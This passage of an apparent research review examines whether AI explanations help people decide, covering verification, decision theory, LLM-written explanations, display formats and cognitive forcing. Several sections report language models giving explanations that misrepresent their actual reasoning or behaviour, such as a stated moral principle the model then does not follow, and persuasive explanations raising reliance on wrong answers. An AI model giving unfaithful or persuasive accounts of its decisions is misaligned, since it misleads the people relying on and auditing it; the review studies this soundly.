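The weakness of explaining overreliance by effort is that researchers can easily adjust their estimates of effort to fit a result they already know. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's explanations failed on reviews because the task was too easy, and on logic questions because the explanations were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if the explanations had helped with the logic questions, researchers could have argued that those questions were hard enough to make help worthwhile. A stricter test would measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and use those times to predict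 overreliance in a new group.

### Explanations that work like proofs

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and AI together beat either alone only if they let people verify the AI's answer. A maze is the ideal case, because a path takes a long time to find but only moments to follow. Computer science has many other problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose that an AI is right with probability *q*, and that a person can always tell whether it is right. The person accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining cases alone, with accuracy *h*. Together they score

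q + (1 − q) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If an AI right 80% of the time gave checkable answers to someone who is right 65% of the time, the pair would reach 93%. (The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person.)

The same type of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, the highlight is reassuring, but the review may end by calling the film terrible. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed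 to make unnecessary.

An explanation can also reveal that the AI's reasoning was bad, for instance if a lung cancer diagnosis rests on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think that this rarely helps enough. The AI often makes mistakes for reasons that sound sensible, and it sometimes gets the right answer for a bad reason, which can lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer. Even a reader who rightly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem. In a maze, for example, a suggested path that goes through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is wrong, but it doesn't show which exit is right, or even that the suggested exit is wrong.

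As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including the mazes, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three, two of which are Bansal's, it did, but people did equally well when they saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

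The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they knew how each study had turned out. It would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had sorted the explanations. Some of their predictions are open to a direct test. They expect that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit wouldn't help, whereas the shortest paths to all three would. (The reader would still have to trust that each path really was the shortest.)

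Many important decisions don't allow verification. No explanation can show a loan officer that an applicant will default, because that depends on things that haven't happened yet. This also complicates the idea of overreliance. Suppose two applicants have identical records and the model recommends both. An officer approves both loans, and one applicant repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the model correctly in the first case and too much in the second, although the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time.

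For a single decision, they consider fidelity less important than verifiability. If an AI guessed the exit and a separate program then drew a valid path to it, the path would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer but would still prove the answer right. The maze experiments used no model at all. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong and generated the paths to match. Some of the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance therefore comes from experiments in which the explanations did not describe a model's reasoning.

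### No new information for an ideal reader

Guo and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They derive from it the result, mentioned earlier, that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the model's output.

The proof is short. Let *x* be everything the officer knows about Dana, ŷ the model's output and *z* the explanation. A program computes *z* from *x* and ŷ, so anyone who has these two could in principle work out *z*. Learning it therefore leaves the probability of repayment unchanged:

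P(repays | x, ŷ, z) = P(repays | x, ŷ)

An ideal reasoner chooses the option with the best expected score given these probabilities. If the probabilities stay the same, so do the decision and its expected score. Guo and colleagues derive this result formally from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which gives the conditions under which one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. By the same reasoning, an ideal reasoner learns nothing new from the model's output itself if *x* includes every feature the model used.

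Real officers reason imperfectly, and Guo and colleagues define three values to measure how much explanations could therefore help them. Suppose that 70% of a bank's applicants repay. Someone who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 70% of the time. An ideal reasoner with the applicants' files would be right 85% of the time. The bank's officers, who see the files and the model's output, are right 78% of the time.

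- The theoretic value is 85 − 70 = 15 points. It is the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the files, and it is the same for every type of explanation.
- The human-complementary value is 85 − 78 = 7 points, the part that the officers' decisions don't yet capture. (Strictly, the 78 should be the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the officers' decisions. The two are equal here if both their approvals and their refusals are right more often than wrong.)
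- If officers get 80% right once they also see the explanation, its behavioural value is 2 of the possible 7 points.

Researchers can sometimes tell from the first two values that an experiment isn't worth running. If the files hardly improve on the 70%, or if officers already use nearly all the information in them, no explanation of this kind can add much.

Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal's data on reviews. Participants had seen highlights for the model's preferred answer, highlights for both possible answers, a mixture of the two that depended on the case, or highlights from human experts. Compared with seeing only the model's answer and confidence, seeing highlights changed accuracy by 0 to 1 percentage points on book reviews and by −2 to 0 points on beer reviews. The experts' highlights made no difference. The clearest effect was a 2-point drop in accuracy on beer reviews (95%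 confidence interval 1 to 3) when participants saw highlights for both answers.

The analysis suggests this is because nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book without an explanation, for example. For the fake hotel reviews, however, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available information, so explanations could add much more.

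Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on book and beer reviews, but they made the calculation after the results were known. The calculation also requires grouping similar texts, since no two reviews are identical, and the size of the values depends on how the program groups them. The information in an explanation also can't fully explain why explanations help people, because random heatmaps helped almost as much as real ones on the hotel reviews.

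They argue, against Fok and Weld, that verification matters only if the explanation itself reveals the right answer. An explanation can also prompt people to use what they already know, as the warning about an unreliable model can. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns someone who already combines such knowledge perfectly with the model's output.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and an explanation that makes an answer look less likely could count as a weak form of it. They also set a higher standard than Guo and colleagues, asking whether people and AI together beat either alone, rather than whether the explanation improves on the prediction alone. Buçinca's explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, which met the lower standard but not the higher one, because the AI was right 75% of the time. Those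 six points would be worth having for a bank that must keep a human in charge by law, but a bank that is free to automate the decision would have no reason to pay for the officer.

Guo and colleagues also point out that explanations can't help someone who knows nothing about how the features and the model's outputs relate to the truth, unless the explanations state that relationship directly. Such a person has no basis for judging whether a reason is good. This may explain Berger and colleagues' finding, since feedback is one way people learn which reasons tend to go with correct answers.

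### Where the argument breaks

The first premise is that more accurate and more complete explanations give people better mental models. The evidence for this is reasonable for accuracy and weaker for completeness. The second premise, that people can understand such explanations with an acceptable amount of time and effort, holds for short explanations and for readers with enough time.

The third premise, that understanding a model leads to better decisions, doesn't always hold. The two-feature apartment formula helped people understand the model but not use it better. The rules in Alufaisan's experiment didn't clearly help people tell good predictions from bad ones. In the food experiment, two kinds of explanation helped people predict the AI equally well, but people corrected it 15 points more often with one than with the other.

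Understanding a model may still improve decisions for experts at least, who know the subject well enough to see where the model's reasoning goes wrong. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well each person understands the model and then check whether those who understand it better catch more of its mistakes.

Explanations can also improve decisions without giving anyone a better mental model, by pointing to something in the case that a person can check even when they can't verify the final answer. Dana's loan officer can't verify that she will default, but if the explanation shows that two missed payments counted against her, the officer can check the bank statement to see whether she missed them.

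## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain Dana's refusal in a sentence that a loan officer might have written: "Dana has a steady job, but her income is low and she has missed two payments." People can read this without learning how to use a chart or a decision tree, but the explanation's fidelity is hard to check. Researchers can delete the facts it mentions and see whether the model's answer changes, as they do with highlighted features. With language models, though, the result is hard to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may also keep classifying a text as positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

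A language model can write equally fluent explanations for approving a loan and for refusing it. "Dana has held the same job for five years, and her debt is less than half her income" sounds like a good reason to lend. A reader who judges an explanation by how sensible it sounds could accept an explanation for either decision.

### Reasoning, summaries and justifications

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a language model. The text that Dana's loan officer reads could come from three stages of the process. The examples are invented.

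| Text | When the model writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Before the answer | "Income £30,000, debt £12,000. That's 40%, manageable. Two missed payments, though. Wait, five years in the same job. Still, £30,000 leaves little room for another repayment. Refuse." |
| Summary | After the reasoning, as a shorter version of it | "A low income outweighed a steady job." |
| Justification | After the answer | "Two recent missed payments suggest that she would struggle with another monthly repayment." |

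A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards can't. Even so, the reasoning may not be a true account of the decision, because refusal may have been the likely answer from the start and the model may have produced steps that lead there. If the reasoning is misleading, a summary can describe it accurately and still mislead readers about the model.

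Asking a language model to explain its answer can change that answer, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues for evaluating the fidelity, plausibility and usefulness of such explanations separately.

### Good for training, hard to read

Developers often train small language models on the written reasoning of larger ones. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests whether the best training material is also the easiest for people to follow. It compares four kinds of text for questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The first is the full reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the second, a summary of that reasoning, and the third, a separate explanation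 of the answer. The fourth is a short series of correct steps, which an ordinary program produced by picking out the relevant facts.

The researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, paired with the correct answers. They also recruited four groups of 25 people, and each group read and rated five examples of one kind.

| Text | "I could follow each step" (1–5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
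| DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps from a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's reasoning worked best for three of the four models, but people found that reasoning the hardest to follow and the most frustrating. They found the program's steps the easiest to follow, though these were among the worst to train on.

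Bhambri and colleagues conclude that text can be useful to a model without making sense to a person. They cite earlier experiments in which models learned better from incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers. Their own experiment doesn't show why text that helps a model can fail to help a reader, but the way language models work suggests a reason. A model uses the text it writes before its answer as working memory. Long reasoning with repeated checks gives a small model many intermediate steps to imitate, including the search for the relevant facts, which the program's steps leave out. A reader already has the answer and wants to know which facts support it, so abandoned ideas just add text to read and discard.

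The ratings don't show how well people understood anything, because nobody had to predict an answer or find a mistake. R1's answers were all correct, too, since the researchers had removed the others. A short summary might be pleasant to read and still leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong, which a patient reader of the full text could have found. (The paper calls the ratings medians, but figures such as 4.84 look like averages.)

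### More reliance on right and wrong answers

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help people follow more of a model's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Half of the 320 participants judged whether someone had a high income, using the same census data as Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment with rules. The other half judged whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right about three-quarters of the time on incomes and two-thirds on students.

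For each task, 40 people saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw its reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o gave its prediction before its reasons, so these were justifications rather than the reasoning behind the answer. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Giving reasons, in any style, did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44). People who saw neutral reasons followed GPT-4o significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. People followed GPT-4o less with the extremely persuasive style than with the neutral one, possibly because the exaggerated language put them off. The researchers had expected the extremely persuasive style to increase reliance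 most. People also took longer to decide with this style, although the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding reasons led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. This comparison was exploratory, but it would explain why people relied on the model more without becoming more accurate. Even if reliance had risen equally for right and wrong predictions, following a model with 70% accuracy in 5 more cases out of 100 would have raised people's accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size usually wouldn't detect.

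*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the prices in German online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on the photographs and technical details, and half of them also saw a written explanation. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

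| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in the first row was significant (p = 0.007). The small fall in the second row could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Together they changed overall accuracy by

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9 points

so explanations did improve decisions here. The improvement came from following the advice more often, and the researchers found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have added 1.2 points. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, and would have reached 75% by copying GPT-5.1.

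The experiment also tested the effect of showing participants what GPT-5.1 concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, in addition to its overall advice. Seeing these separate conclusions raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). The effect appeared when the two conclusions agreed. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the conclusions agreed. The participants' assumption was reasonable, because in ordinary use agreement between two sources is often a good sign.

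Models stronger than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are now in use. Relying more on a model helps more on average when the model is more accurate, but people won't necessarily catch more of its remaining mistakes. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models and found them similar enough to the earlier ones to expect much the same results, but they haven't yet tested the new explanations on people.

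*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A bank could apply this by having the language model write "probably" in Dana's explanation only when its estimate is uncertain. The method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer would still produce a confident explanation.

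Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest the larger change of treating a model's explanation as an argument for the reader to weigh. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. On this view, an explanation's value doesn't lie in showing how the model reached its answer, yet they maintain that nobody can safely act on an explanation that lacks fidelity.

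These positions are compatible if the need for fidelity depends on what the reader is doing. A loan officer can check whether Dana missed payments, regardless of what caused the model's answer. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises women needs to know what actually caused the answer, and a good argument about missed payments could hide that.

### Reading the explanation or the evidence

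*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) began as a study of trust but mostly reports how little attention people paid to the explanations. It analyses data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The explanations all showed how much each feature mattered, and no language model wrote them.

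In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who were shown it, 87% didn't follow it. Some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong, but most probably never read it, since people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases. This case was also unusually easy because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. On average, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

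Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, people with text explanations took about 4 times as long over their final choice, people with bar charts 3.2 times and people with highlights 1.9 times. But people who decided within two seconds were right more often (75% of the time) than people who took more than 20 seconds (67%), perhaps because people slowed down for harder cases.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people check an AI's explanations against the documents it had used. The 208 participants evaluated the AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model much weaker than the best current ones. Everyone saw its verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's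 uncertainty, which listed the passages that had made it more or less certain. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

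The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The difference was in that direction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict (p = 0.16). It didn't affect their trust or their confidence either.

One reason may be that the explanations of uncertainty were hard to follow. One claim was that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, and a document said that a professor had *not* said this. The explanation listed the whole sentence as evidence against the claim, then listed part of it as evidence for the claim. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". This may accurately reflect how the model read the sentence, in which case the explanation traded comprehensibility for fidelity. All participants also saw the certainty percentage, so the written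 version had less to add than the reworded explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

The clearest effect was that people with a written explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, although people still said they used the evidence more than any other source. Opening fewer documents didn't measurably increase overreliance, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the important passages. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people avoid overreliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment couldn't test this. The experiment also allowed cautious decisions, because people who doubted the AI could ask for more research without penalty, whereas a loan officer eventually has to approve or refuse.

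Participants couldn't see who had written the documents, and some looked for other signs of quality. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the sources were hidden. A reader who checks the evidence can therefore still be misled by how convincing it looks.

### Displays that help readers find mistakes

Changing the layout of written reasoning, without changing its content, might make mistakes easier to find. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 undergraduates. Each student checked ten solutions to school-level maths problems, and nine of the solutions contained a deliberate error. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had converted the solutions into four formats: ordinary text, text that appeared one step at a time,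 lines of simple computer code, and a graph that connected each quantity to the calculation it came from. The last three also had buttons for moving through the steps, matching colours for the same quantity and a summary of the problem.

| Format | Correct judgements | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
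| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The judgements alone are weak evidence because nine of the ten solutions contained errors, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. A format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Finding the wrong step is a better test because it takes more than general suspicion, and students did this significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant.

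The results don't show that the graph itself helped, since the interactive formats also had colours, buttons and a summary, and didn't differ significantly from one another in the share of correct judgements. The paper also gives exactly the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judgements, wrong steps and time. Three different measures would almost never produce this by chance, so at least two of the figures are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons with ordinary text don't have this problem.

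Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *GRAPHIONALE*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write reasons for answers to puzzles, then presented the same reasons as either organised text or a graph. In the graph, each box held a short statement, and lines showed which statements supported or contradicted others. The 204 participants did either verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park, or visual ones, in which they chose the shape that completed a pattern. They first answered each puzzle without help, then read the reasons and gave a final answer. For 5 of the 15 puzzles, the researchers had asked GPT-5.4 to argue for a wrong answer.

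The table shows the difference between the graph and the text, and every difference in it is statistically significant.

| Effect of the graph | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Workload rating | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

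On verbal puzzles, the graph also made people follow wrong answers 14.4 points less often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the reduction was 19.9 points. Yet people liked the graph less than the text. On visual puzzles, they liked the graph more and found it more engaging and helpful, although it made their decisions worse. Choosing the format that users prefer would therefore lead to worse decisions on both kinds of puzzle.

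Wang and colleagues think the graph helped when its structure matched the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of statements that follow from one another, so readers can easily spot a box with a false statement or a line between two statements where one doesn't follow from the other. In a visual puzzle, readers have to turn each statement back into shapes and compare them with the picture. Participants asked for marks on the picture, which the experiment didn't test. The poor result therefore applies to graphs made of statements, and a different kind of diagram might do better.

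The graph increased reported workload on both kinds of puzzle but improved decisions on only one. On the verbal puzzles, the extra effort may have come from following the logic closely enough to find mistakes. People who said they enjoy thinking hard had the largest drop in following wrong answers, but they also rejected right answers more often. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the interactive formats took no more time than ordinary text, but the solutions had only four to seven steps of simple arithmetic.

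### Predicting a model from its own explanation

The best evidence for written explanations comes from tests of whether they help an observer predict the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The observers were five other language models, not people.

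The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between observers' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy, depending on the model, a gain of about 4 to 11 percentage points. For example, an improvement from 80% to 85% would close 25% of the gap. Explanations helped most for predictions about diabetes and least for moral dilemmas. Observers could not have predicted every answer, because the models sometimes answered the same question differently, but this accounted for only a minority of the shortfall from perfect accuracy in the two models that the researchers checked.

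A gain could come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it described the model's own reasons. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and fell less for the other families. Models' own explanations therefore contain some information that another model's don't. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of it came from reasons that another model could have given.

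Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle implied the same choice, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. The explanation was clear and easy to apply, but it misrepresented how the model would behave.

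Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used GPT-4, a much older model, and yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. The 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth report no significance test for the two-point gain, and some of it could come from participants considering the questions a second time.

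Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation than people did. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a weaker observer model improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer helped about as much as a justification written after it. Part of this improvement may be artificial, because the observer models also judged whether they had enough information to make a prediction, and an explanation could have prompted them to attempt more questions. On the questions that people answered, the observer model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results from model observers show that explanations contain useful information about a model, but they are a poor guide to how much of that information people will use.

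The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a general reason that also settled the new question. When asked whether few US students were guaranteed a school lunch, for instance, one participant used GPT-4's earlier point that lunch programmes serve students who qualify. Other explanations contained a detail that seemed relevant but wasn't. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead someone to replace a correct first guess with a wrong one.

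## Choosing and designing an explanation for a task

A bank explaining its model has to decide how much detail to show, when to show it and to whom. Progressive disclosure, a popular compromise, shows people a short explanation first and lets them open more detail when they want it. In theory, this offers the benefits of a full explanation without the workload.

### Summary or full detail

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. The explanations described the data used to train an AI system, including how it was collected and which uses it suited. For the bank's model, such an explanation might show that few past customers were self-employed, which would give a loan officer a reason to doubt the model's outputs for self-employed applicants.

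The explanations were either summarized or detailed, and appeared either all at once or with parts that opened on request (progressive disclosure). Participants used them to assess an AI system and list its strengths and weaknesses. Detailed explanations increased workload, but participants preferred them and gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the workload, although participants felt they had learned more with it.

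There may have been little overload to relieve. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that even the detailed explanations had an average workload of only 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

A page about the project on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), reports the results differently from the paper. It says that showing detail in steps produced the best critiques, at a workload close to that of summaries, and that showing detail all at once did not consistently beat summaries. It also says that people preferred summaries, which contradicts the paper, and its workload claim is hard to reconcile with the paper. The page gives no averages or test results, so the paper is the better source.

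According to the same page, each participant saw only one of the four versions, which would mean eight people per group. With groups that small, two averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all 16 people who saw steps with the 16 who didn't lowers the required difference to about one standard deviation, which is still a large effect. The experiment therefore can't rule out that steps reduce workload somewhat.

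The case for detailed explanations also rests mostly on how people felt. Anik and Bunt consider the accuracy of critiques a limited measure of understanding, because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also saw people skip parts of the detailed explanations, and warn that such readers may overestimate what they know. A bank could reasonably offer its officers the full description of the training data, but it should test whether they notice the gap in the data on self-employed customers.

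How an explanation is presented can matter, as well as how much detail it gives. In an experiment with 39 people, Anik and Bunt explained the training data of an automated hiring system either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected what people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

### Adding detail in stages

Older experiments with the E-meter, a program that rates the mood of a text as someone types, show why designers find progressive disclosure attractive. One version showed only an overall gauge, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Before using either, the 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 preferred each version. Thirteen people called the colouring distracting, although workload ratings did not differ between versions.

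Some people preferred the plain gauge because they misunderstood it. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it thought it used the context of their writing, but both versions only added up weights for single words. Hiding the detail also hid the program's mistakes. The researchers proposed showing a short explanation first, then the most influential words, then the rest, but they did not test this full sequence.

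In another E-meter experiment, 53 people spent up to 23% longer on the coloured words when the rating differed from their own view. Showing detail only on request, known as progressive disclosure, may therefore work well for surprising outputs. But a loan officer also needs to catch wrong outputs that look reasonable, and she has no reason to click for more detail on those. If a bank uses progressive disclosure, the first screen should include anything that could reveal an error.

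The explanations in *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) give people one rule for ordinary cases, then add exceptions for unusual ones. The program divides the cases into groups, fits a weighted sum to the largest group, and describes the other groups by how their weights differ from the largest group's. For example, a bathroom might add $17,000 to the predicted price of most houses and another $51,000 in large houses.

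A single formula with *n* weights is easy to remember but may describe the model poorly. Separate formulas for *k* groups are more faithful but require *k* × *n* weights. An incremental explanation needs at most that many, because the program sets differences between the groups' formulas to zero where it can. With four features and two groups, separate formulas have eight weights, while an incremental explanation with one nonzero difference has five.

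The format should suit loan officers better than applicants like Dana. Loan officers can reuse the basic rule for months, while applicants would have to learn both the rule and its exception to understand one letter.

### Pairing explanations that correct each other

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation to prevent the most likely misreading of the first. Suppose cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. A list of feature weights might lead the patient to think lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual might show that lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction with less effort. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that those two features matter most, but the weights would correct that impression.

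To choose a pair, Xuan and colleagues define the new information that explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* as

gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in *Y* and I(X; Y) is the amount the two share. The overlap should be small but not zero, so that readers can connect the explanations. Rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, since both state which feature values decide the output. A counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features for the whole model have too little in common.

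These formulas are hard to apply. The researchers suggest estimating H from features such as an explanation's length and number of new concepts, but these counts can't measure how much information two explanations share. They also hadn't tested any pairs of explanations on people when they proposed the method. In the tank game described earlier, people who saw two kinds of explanation described the program better but did not consistently predict its moves better. A designer should therefore add a second explanation only to prevent a specific and serious misreading, and check that it does.

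### Getting people to think before they accept an answer

A better explanation won't help people who don't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people think about the problem. They analysed results from 199 people who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates as an explanation.

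In some designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Each person tried two designs.

| Finding the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
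| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but brought no significant overall improvement. The averages suggest why. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people must have been right on about 72% of the others when they saw the explanation at once, and on about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time:

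5 ÷ (19 + 5) = 0.21

Accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points if the AI were wrong 10% of the time. The bank might still accept this drop if a bad loan costs much more than a wrongly refused one. The 5-point loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, so the bank should measure it on its own cases.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a bank has little reason to choose the one that users find most irritating.

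Forcing may help people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helps others, but the evidence is limited. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could easily be chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

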